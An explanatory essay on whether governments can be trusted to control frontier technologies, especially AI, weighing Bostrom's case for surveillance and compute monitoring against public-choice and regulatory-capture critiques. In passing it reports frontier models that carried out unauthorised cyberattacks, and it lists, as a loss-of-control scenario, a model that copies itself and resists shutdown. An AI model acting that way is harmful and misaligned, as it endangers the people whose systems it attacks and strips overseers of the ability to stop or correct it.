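# Whether states can be relied on to govern frontier technologies: the record in pandemics and war, and the danger of state power

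## What it means to rely on a state, and why the question has two sides

A frontier technology is one at the edge of what is possible, and nobody yet knows its largest effects, good or bad. The most relevant examples here are nuclear weapons, biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People have usually looked to the state to keep such technologies from causing a catastrophe, because it can ban products, inspect laboratories and imprison offenders. Some critics of this approach think governments are too clumsy for the task, while others think the powers governments would need are more dangerous than the technology.

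An episode from June 2026 is consistent with all of these views. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department cited national security but gave no details, and the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported the commerce secretary's explanation that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

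If the officials had good grounds, say because the models would have let criminals into hospital networks, then the public needs an authority that can halt a release in one afternoon. But if they had misjudged the danger, or wanted to retaliate against a company that the Defense Department had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in March (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026), they would have sent the same letter with the same effect, and a customer reading about it could not have told the difference. A press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), quotes Anthropic as wanting the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

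An authority that can keep a system from the public may also keep it for itself. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government a new model 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners". The order sets no date by which anyone else must get access. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a legal analysis of the order, points out that officials and a developer could therefore agree never to release a model beyond a small group. It presents this only as a possibility, and concedes that the order may come to nothing.

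### An old problem

The difficulty is at least as old as the United States Constitution. In February 1788 a New York newspaper printed *The Federalist 51*, an essay in favour of ratifying the Constitution that is now usually credited to James Madison, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. Madison (1788) wrote that "you must first enable the government to controul the governed", and then oblige it to control itself.

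The first step mattered to Americans in 1788 because they had lived under a government too weak to act. The University of Utah's *51st Federalist*, a commentary on the essay, describes Shays' Rebellion, an armed rising in Massachusetts. The governor asked the national Congress for troops, but Congress could neither raise them nor pay for them. He turned to his own state militia and found that there was none, so he collected private contributions and hired a volunteer army.

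Madison assumed that officials would have poor motives, so for the second step he relied mainly on elections, and then on what he called "auxiliary precautions". Each branch of government should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no branch should depend on another for its pay. The officials in each branch should have both the legal means and a personal reason to resist the others when they overreach, so that one official's ambition blocks another's. In a federation, the national and state governments also watch each other.

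Madison's doubts about giving the executive an absolute veto over legislation bear closely on the power to stop a technology. He doubted that the veto would be safe or sufficient, because the executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He was no more hopeful about a guardian who stands above society, such as a hereditary ruler, who may side with an unjust majority or turn on everyone.

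Two centuries later, the political scientist Barry Weingast gave the dilemma its best-known modern form in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). A government able to protect its citizens' property and enforce their contracts can also take their wealth. A weak government does not solve the problem. An essay from the Hoover Institution, drawing on Thomas Hobbes, explains that people make few agreements when nobody can enforce them, and that an enforcer has to be able to compel. Weingast's answer was limited government, meaning institutions that *credibly* commit a state to honouring rights. A promise is credible when the state cannot break it or would suffer for breaking it. He traced how such commitments arose in England and the United States, and gave much of the credit to federalism, which splits power between levels of government.

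Weingast's argument about wealth also applies to AI, but a frontier model may add directly to the power of whoever controls it, whereas seizing a farm makes a government a little richer. For example, a government that takes exclusive control of the best available system for finding software flaws becomes better at breaking into other people's computers, including those of its critics.

### Four terms

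*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions by gathering information, raising money, employing skilled people and enforcing rules. To enforce a ban on filthy restaurant kitchens, a city needs a list of kitchens, inspectors who know what to look for, money to pay them, and a way to close restaurants whose owners ignore the inspectors. In the 1780s, the governor of Massachusetts had plenty of authority but almost no capacity.

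*Market failure* occurs when private parties, each acting in their own interest, produce a result that is worse for all, for example because some of the harm falls on others. In the textbook example, a factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the fish that die downstream, so the factory pollutes more than the town would choose if everyone affected had a say. Markets can also fail when benefits spill over to others. Firms spend too little on research because others profit from what they discover (Conversable Economist, 2021). An AI developer can face both problems at once. It collects the revenue from an early release while strangers bear part of the risk, and competitors gain from any safety research it pays for and shares.

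*Government failure* is a public intervention that leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would have. For decades, the US Civil Aeronautics Board restricted the entry of new airlines, which kept travellers from getting the cheaper flights those airlines could have offered. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* reports that the economist used this example to argue that the legal way to gain a monopoly is through government. An expensive or irritating policy is not a failure by this definition if every feasible alternative would have been worse.

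*Concentration of power* means that one person or a small group can make decisions for a society that no one else can check or reverse. A small example is the chairman of a residents' association who holds the only bank card, picks the auditor and counts the votes. He may be honest, but the neighbours will have no remedy if he stops. Concentration differs from capacity. A state is capable if its tax office can collect nearly everything it is owed, but its power is still divided if a shopkeeper can beat that office in court. The directors of a company could also come to hold concentrated power.

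### Competence, motive and reversibility

"Can we rely on the state?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

A state is competent if it can do the job. To use a power to stop AI releases well, it must be able to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one in time, and enforce its decision. Evidence on competence comes from results, such as how fast officials noticed a threat, how often they were right, and what their measures cost.

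Motive is about whether they will do it for the public. The most pessimistic answer comes from the economist Anthony de Jasay. Hester Peirce set out his views with approval in *Alligators in Nirvana* while serving as a US financial regulator, though one sceptical of much regulation. De Jasay held that where citizens disagree, a state cannot serve all of them and will pursue its own ends, above all more discretion for itself. When officials say that helping one group at another's expense raises total welfare, that is, in his view, another way of saying they chose to favour the first group. He added that a failed policy can enlarge the state's powers, because officials then ask for more authority to repair the damage. His account does not fit every public body, since health inspectors do close dirty kitchens owned by the mayor's friends. It is harder to dismiss the narrower worry that a power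 remains after the officials who asked for it have left, so trusting the present ones settles little. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, from the law-and-economics centre ICLE, quotes its scholar Kristian Stout warning that the June order could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

Reversibility means that someone can correct the state when competence or motive has failed. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the same department that had imposed the controls lifted them after talks with the company. A correction that depends on the goodwill of the official who made the mistake gives less protection than one that a court, a legislature or the voters can force.

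The harm may also be irreversible. If officials wrongly hold back a drug this year, a company can still release it next year, though too late for patients who die in the meantime. But nobody can recall a pathogen that has escaped and spread. People who most fear the technology tend to think of permanent losses like this, while people who most fear the state tend to think of a government that nobody can vote out anymore. Both groups have a reason to put caution first, but they favor opposite policies.

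Separating the questions of competence, motive and reversibility guards against the common mistake of treating evidence about one as an answer to another. A bungled testing programme is evidence of a government's incompetence but reveals little about its intentions. A secret police force can be highly competent and still have bad aims. Greater competence makes a bad motive more dangerous, so "build a more capable state" is good advice only where something can also be said about motive and reversibility. Reversibility probably deserves the most attention of the three, because nobody can know in advance how able or well-meaning the officials in the next emergency will be.

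### Compared with what?

A poor record on all three counts would not settle whether to rely on the state, because that record must be compared with those of the alternatives. Demsetz made this point in 1969, in an argument with fellow economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had reasoned that even perfectly competitive markets would put the wrong amount of money into invention, since risk is costly to shift and information is costly to pass on. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, to finance research.

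In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) accepted that markets fall short of the ideal but argued that this alone does not settle which institution to choose. He criticized Arrow for taking a "nirvana approach", in which the economist compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one and calls the existing one inefficient because it falls short. Demsetz proposed comparing real institutions with each other and choosing whichever seemed likely to come closest to the ideal. Peirce illustrates the error with a story from the economist George Stigler, about a judge at an opera contest who hears the first singer make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second, whom he has not heard.

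Demsetz found three fallacies in the nirvana approach. "The grass is always greener" is the opera judge's mistake of assuming that the untried arrangement must be better. The "free lunch" is treating a remedy as costless. If shifting a risk costs more than the shift would gain, leaving the risk where it lies wastes nothing. "The people could be different" is designing an institution for people who are bolder or more public-spirited than the ones available. Demsetz allowed that Arrow's public financiers might take risks that private investors shun, but someone would have to demonstrate it, because a government is also a group of people.

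Demsetz aimed this test at admirers of government, and free-market writers have often used it since, but it applies equally to arguments for markets. Someone who lists the blunders of health agencies in a pandemic and concludes that AI companies should govern themselves has assumed, without checking, that the companies would do better. Someone who moves from a company's reckless release straight to a government licence makes the same mistake. Having no state at all is hardly a real option if the Hoover essay is right that no well-developed market has existed without a well-developed political system around it. For frontier AI, the serious candidates are governments as they are, companies as they are, and various divisions of labour between them.

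The test is harder to apply to a new technology than to airlines, because nobody has yet governed AI systems much more capable than today's. But we can look at how states and companies behaved when something comparable was at stake, in pandemics, weapons programmes, past emergencies and the short history of frontier AI itself. This evidence is indirect, but it is still better than a comparison with an imaginary regulator or company.

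### The question in 2026, and four answers to it

The matter became urgent in 2026 because AI systems grew more capable, and began to do damage, faster than governments decided who was in charge of them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, describes frontier models that solve long, multistep problems on their own and that have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. In September six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as audits, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In an AP-NORC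 poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters gave the Democrats both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of those in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Bills on safety standards, independent evaluation and incident reporting are therefore circulating in Congress, but AP found no consensus on which should become law.

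There are four competing positions on that choice. Advocates of strong state control hold that only a powerful public authority can stop a technology that could let a few people do catastrophic harm. Sceptics of government competence reply that officials will act too late, ban the wrong things and hold back inventions that would have protected people. Those who see state power as the greater danger argue that a government equipped to control frontier AI could use that control, and the AI, to escape every check on its power. Defenders of a capable but constrained state want public bodies with the skill and authority to act, and courts, legislatures and rival institutions strong enough to overrule them.

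## The case for strong state control

Advocates of strong state control worry that some future invention could let a handful of people kill on a scale that only great powers can today. A society that catches most but not all of its murderers might not survive such an invention for long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops this worry into a full argument.

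### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he credits to luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom's main illustration is a nuclear bomb that anyone could build. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. The US government might have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It might have confiscated all glass, but pieces would have remained scattered across the landscape for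 years. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have destroyed many cities, and the survivors would have lived with paid informants and police raids on their homes.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in world output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how bad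 an outcome must be before people would reasonably accept drastic political change to avoid it.

The default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
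- People and governments have the usual human range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and three of his examples illustrate different types. In "easy nukes", the example of the homemade bomb, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will sooner or later carry it out. In "safe first strike", only powerful states have the weapon, but whoever fires first survives, so neither side dares to wait. The Cold War might have gone this way if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. In "worse global warming", emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three, and billions of people each still gain a little by emitting.

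In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, well-meaning physicists run an experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom considers this extremely improbable but points out that experts can miscalculate. The scientists behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

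### How good the policing would have to be

An example with invented numbers shows why the argument leads to such demanding policing. Suppose N people have the means to cause a devastating disaster, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that T years pass without a disaster is then (1 − 0.000001) raised to the power N × T.

| People with the means | Chance of escaping for 1 year | For 10 years | For 100 years | Share of attempts police must stop for a 90% chance over 100 years |
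|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | none |
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically nil | 99.9% |

The people in the last row are no more wicked than those in the first, but more of them have the means. A police force that stopped nine in ten attempts would be about good enough if 10,000 people had the means. If a million did, there would be only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a decade without a successful attempt.

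Making people less destructive helps surprisingly little. If everyone in the last row became half as likely to act, the chance of escaping for ten years would still be under 1 per cent. Bostrom, reasoning differently, estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The number needed to cause devastation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, because nobody knows whether a black ball would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Halving the number of would-be destroyers matters in only a small part of that range.

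The table's results depend entirely on its inputs, and nobody knows the true values for any real technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 people worldwide, but he cites no data for this. People also copy one another, so their attempts would not be independent. In the "easy nukes" scenario, it would take hundreds of separate attacks to reach his threshold, whereas a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen could be enough.

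### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom argues that ending all invention would be unrealistic, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but expects this only to buy time wherever a weapon remains much easier to develop than the defence against it. For a general solution he turns to preventive policing to stop individuals and global governance to restrain states. Some dangers would require both. If one engineered virus could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, and other countries would have grounds for complaint.

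He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and an AI system interprets the recordings from its cameras and microphones in real time. When the system finds something suspicious, it alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Such a system would take years to build, but instructions for a new weapon might spread within days, so he raises the possibility of building the capability in advance and leaving it largely unused.

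Bostrom calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one consideration that others may outweigh, and he does not claim that the world should adopt them, all things considered. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

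He also discusses the danger of tyranny. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If the wrong ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He chose the name "freedom tag" for its Orwellian sound. In a note, he treats tyranny as a possible vulnerability. Rulers who kill their own population now risk revolt and economic collapse, and AI police and robot workers could remove those risks, though he thinks the same technology would often give rulers less reason to kill. As a partial safeguard, he suggests a system that works only when several independent parties consent.

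### The argument applied to AI

Bostrom's paper barely discusses the dangers of AI itself, but one note describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. The race has the same structure as the "safe first strike" scenario, with companies in place of superpowers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a race of this kind at the centre of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He argued that no start-up could keep such a system safe from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command it, and he compared private development to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected AI companies to work with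 the state much as defence contractors do, and trusted a military chain of command under constitutional checks more than a company's management.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but at the end of 2026 private companies were still building the leading models. The government had asked to see new models early, had forced Anthropic to switch two off for 18 days, and had signed a largely voluntary accord with the industry. He was right that officials would come to treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, but so far they have mostly tried to control who may use the models and have left companies to build them.

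Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks the narrower question of whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. As long as training requires so much hardware, inspectors can monitor it by watching a limited number of data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner could copy it onto storage the size of an ordinary hard drive, and there is no way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

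The regime he has in mind would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that undermines the limit. Countries would check each other's compliance, which has some precedent in the START treaties, where the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, in four groups:

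- They lose track of the chips, for instance through smuggling, or cannot trust the devices that monitor them.
- The limit on training stops working, because developers learn to train across many small sites or need less computing for the same result.
- A company builds or releases a dangerous model, or releases one that can copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down.
- Politics gets in the way, as when society comes to depend on AI, companies lobby against restraint or major powers refuse inspections.

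He rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model. He cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model took 100,000 chips to train today and the requirement fell threefold a year, fewer than two chips would be enough after ten years. If it fell sixtyfold a year, it would reach that level in less than three years. These trends may well slow, but they show how a technology could move from the first row of the table above towards the last.

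Barnett wants governments to prepare now because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. Governments would track chips, fund monitoring technology, require companies to report dangerous capabilities and begin talks with China. These measures would cost relatively little and would not themselves halt anything.

This is probably the strongest form of the case for state control of AI, because a government that starts watching a few hundred data centres early enough may never need to watch everyone's laptop. But Barnett notes that the infrastructure that can halt AI is largely the same as that needed to slow or steer it. A government could therefore also use it to decide which companies may build powerful systems, or to reserve those systems for itself.

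Two proposals from the American left go beyond preparation. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Under a form of licensing, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Sanders argued that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, letting them go further is irresponsible.

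The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Its reach would depend heavily on how officials interpret those words, since deceiving humans could include bluffing at poker. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to pursue such an agreement. Roll Call also quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

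In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take over the companies and give their owners nothing. In the French nationalizations of the 1980s, by contrast, the state paid owners generously. Ackerman first made the case in a column for the news outlet Zeteo at the end of October, then reprinted it on 2 November with a clarification because many readers had mistaken it for a bailout plan.

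Ackerman's argument concerns sovereignty as well as safety. A few unelected executives hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Their own researchers say it might kill everyone, and investors expect it to eliminate huge numbers of office jobs. Outsiders cannot tell whether these forecasts are sincere or a way to inflate share prices. Ackerman also objects to a draft bill backed by Anthropic that, by his account, would have regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

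Ackerman says the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. But the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so confiscation without compensation would face a serious challenge in court. Public ownership would also give control of the models to whoever runs the executive branch, and voters who distrust that person would need some further check.

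### Whether better defences could replace surveillance

Maxwell Tabarrok challenges Bostrom most directly in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing that other technologies can usually counter dangerous ones. He says cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or a genetically improved immune system would stop an engineered virus without requiring people to wear surveillance cameras. Even if nuclear bombs were easy to make, people could protect themselves by constructing stronger buildings or spreading out.

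Tabarrok argues that if every black ball has at least one antidote, faster progress may be safer. Drawing several balls at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive before or with the danger. If the antidote comes later, a faster pace shortens the gap. Regulators who try to hold back only dangerous inventions will also hold back antidotes, and law-abiding people will be the first to obey. He says a ban on cheaper uranium enrichment would restrict companies that make fuel for power stations but do much less to stop North Korea.

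Bostrom's side can answer that discovering a defence does not by itself protect anyone. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while defenders have to design a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Faster research does not speed up factories and clinics to the same degree. The defence must also be cheap enough relative to the attack, and some weapons may have no defence at all. Bostrom suspects that nuclear weapons are among them. Tabarrok is optimistic chiefly because technology in general is so powerful, but he cannot show that every danger has an affordable defence. Nor can anyone show that some dangers lack one, and much of the disagreement is about whether such dangers exist.

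Still, even imperfect defences weaken the case for total surveillance. In the last row of the table, police had to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90 per cent would achieve the same rate, because only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. For an engineered virus, they might be checks on who can order synthetic DNA, ordinary police work and rapid vaccination. A skilled attacker who beats one safeguard may be better than average at beating the others, so the combined rate would be lower than 99.9 per cent. But Bostrom himself recommends starting with such partial measures, including background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored DNA suppliers. Tabarrok concedes that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could help.

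Tabarrok's other objection is that a world surveillance state would itself be likely to cause a catastrophe. States caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodians. A global government would need nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep control, and would have reasons to crush dissent and suppress any invention that threatened its position. Having the power to prevent disasters would not guarantee the will to do so, just as governments that could tax pollution often subsidise it. Tabarrok is right about this, though he moves rather quickly from the resentment that such a state would cause to mass executions.

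The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression can create the people the police are looking for. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, surveillance could partly defeat itself. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts but led to ten times as many would let through the same number as a system that stopped 99 per cent. His evidence is mainly the novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, so the size of the effect is unknown.

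Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation. He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Such a map would help regulators target the most dangerous technologies, but Bostrom warns that research into risks can spread dangerous information, and a list of the deadliest possible inventions would also interest people who want to do harm.

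Bostrom could best answer the worry about tyranny by arguing that a limited system of state control, built with safeguards in calmer times, might prevent a far worse one built in panic. He expects that after the first few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept almost anything, including locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a good reason to design such powers before an emergency, but a weaker reason to create them, because people would bear the risk of abuse from the first day, whether or not a black ball ever appeared.

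## The case that governments will get it wrong

Bostrom's preventive policing and Barnett's monitored data centres would both depend on officials who can recognise a dangerous technology, act in time and leave harmless ones alone. Sceptics doubt that even well-meaning, well-funded officials can do this. They think governments fail systematically because of what officials can know and what they are rewarded for, so electing better people would not fix this.

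### Why errors might be systematic

Much of the knowledge needed for good decisions never reaches the people at the top. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, contrasted scientific knowledge with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out the second kind, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality. Prices reflect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without ever hearing about the mine. A ministry allocating tin would have to find out which manufacturers could most easily do without it, and the answer might have changed by then.

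Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge best, though someone still has to choose them. Whether an AI model can help a novice build a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and a small team can test it. But a hospital in Ohio is better placed than officials to judge what it could do with the same model. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong objection to officials deciding which uses of AI deserve support, and a much weaker one to a government laboratory testing for dangerous abilities. Prices do not help much with catastrophic risk either, because most of the people who would die have no part in buying or selling the model.

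A regulated industry can also use its regulator for its own ends. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and benefit from it, above all by keeping out rivals. For example, in the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler's explanation, which ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson, is that a few producers with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

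Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits across the American states. The limits were looser where trucks competed less with the railways, where farmers had more trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways evidently got some of what they wanted, but so did farmers and people who cared about the roads. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made it famous. Another ProMarket essay rejects his rule outright and argues that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a regulation will do good.

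AI companies try to influence the rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. But Stigler's theory is about companies obtaining rules that benefit them, not opposing rules they dislike. It would fit AI better if the leading developers obtained a licensing system that smaller rivals could not afford.

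A third explanation comes from public choice theory, which assumes that officials respond to their own incentives just as buyers and sellers do. The people who make a policy rarely suffer for its mistakes. Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, starts from the fact that firms are funded by sales and agencies by taxes. It is hard to measure how much education or safety an agency has produced, the agency seldom has a competitor, and there is no reliable way to close a programme that fails. Agencies therefore develop private goals, which Wolf calls "internalities", such as a bigger budget or newer equipment. He quotes a businessman who looked into the US Postal Service in 1972 and found that it paid postmasters according to how many employees, branches and trucks they had, so a postmaster who delivered the same letters with fewer trucks would have earned less.

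Politicians win credit for publicising a danger and passing a law, but somebody else has to make the law work years later. Laws also often have side effects that another department has to deal with. When the Environmental Protection Agency set noise standards for aircraft, for example, it did not expect to strain relations with Britain and France over Concorde.

Firms ignore costs that fall on outsiders, and agencies add costs that benefit only the agencies. Wolf thought nobody could say in general which distortion is larger, so he did not conclude that governments do worse than markets. In *Market and Non-Market Failures* (1987) he added that real systems always combine markets and governments.

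### Approving too much and delaying too long

The fourth mechanism is that officials are more likely to be blamed for harm they allow than for benefits they delay. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 patients a year and kill 50. If officials approve it, the 50 can be identified, and their grieving families can hire lawyers. If officials delay it for a year, the 1,000 patients it would have saved die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell who they were. An official who wants to keep her job will therefore ask for another trial.

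*Drug Evaluations*, a paper on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that the agency puts enormous weight on the error of approving a bad drug and largely ignores the error of rejecting a good one. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do the least total harm, given how deadly each disease is. Conventional trials accept a 2.5 per cent chance of passing an ineffective drug. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no existing therapy in their analysis, the least harmful chance was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent.

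The usual standard was therefore too strict by a factor of about ten for one cancer and too lax by a factor of up to two for the other. If officials only feared blame for approvals, we would expect them to be too strict everywhere. These results suggest that their mistake is instead to apply one standard to diseases with very different stakes.

Congress puts pressure on the FDA both for approving drugs and for holding them back. When the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite conflicting studies, two House committees opened an inquiry, as Endpoints News reported in *The FDA has now poked a hornet's nest of controversy*. In February 2026 the Senate Aging Committee held a hearing called *From Regulator to Roadblock*, and in March a senator began investigating the agency's refusal of treatments for rare diseases, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senator Investigates FDA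 Over Rare-Disease Drug Denials* (2026). People with a rare disease know who they are, and organisations speak for them. Most people who would benefit from a delayed AI model don't know it, but the company that built the model knows what it would gain from release and can afford lobbyists. Officials might well face more pressure to release AI than to hold it back.

A bias towards delay can also be the right policy where a mistaken release would do permanent harm. The drug calculation supports this, since its point is that the standard should depend on the stakes.

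Two of the four mechanisms would have opposite effects, since capture should make a regulator too lenient towards established firms and fear of blame should make it too strict. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, the aducanumab inquiry found that FDA staff had helped the manufacturer, Biogen, revise its trials. A sceptic can attribute the drug's approval to capture and the next refusal to fear of blame, and so explain any decision after the fact. To forecast how a government will treat AI, the sceptic has to say beforehand which pressure will be stronger.

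### Thierer's case against government control of AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, applies several of these arguments to AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The essay appeared on 8 June, four days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. It mainly opposes nationalization, both "hard" (public ownership) and "soft" (equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships"). Senator Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. Thierer thinks both plans rest on the dangerous premise that AI is too important to leave to competition and experiment.

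He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which entrepreneurs try things, fail and try again. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to back, and their reviews and licences would protect whatever already exists. Companies would then compete for political favour, and the United States would lose the private investment and dynamism that gave it an advantage over other countries.

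He also fears for free speech, because officials with a stake in AI companies could press them to change what their models tell people. The government has already used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked.

Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as historical support. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with the companies it relies on. President Carter later brought Kahn in to deal with the board. Kahn decided that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he worked with Congress to do so. This is good evidence of capture, but it is also a case of a government correcting its own failure, though slowly. Stigler had already noted that the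 board had not admitted one new trunk airline since 1938.

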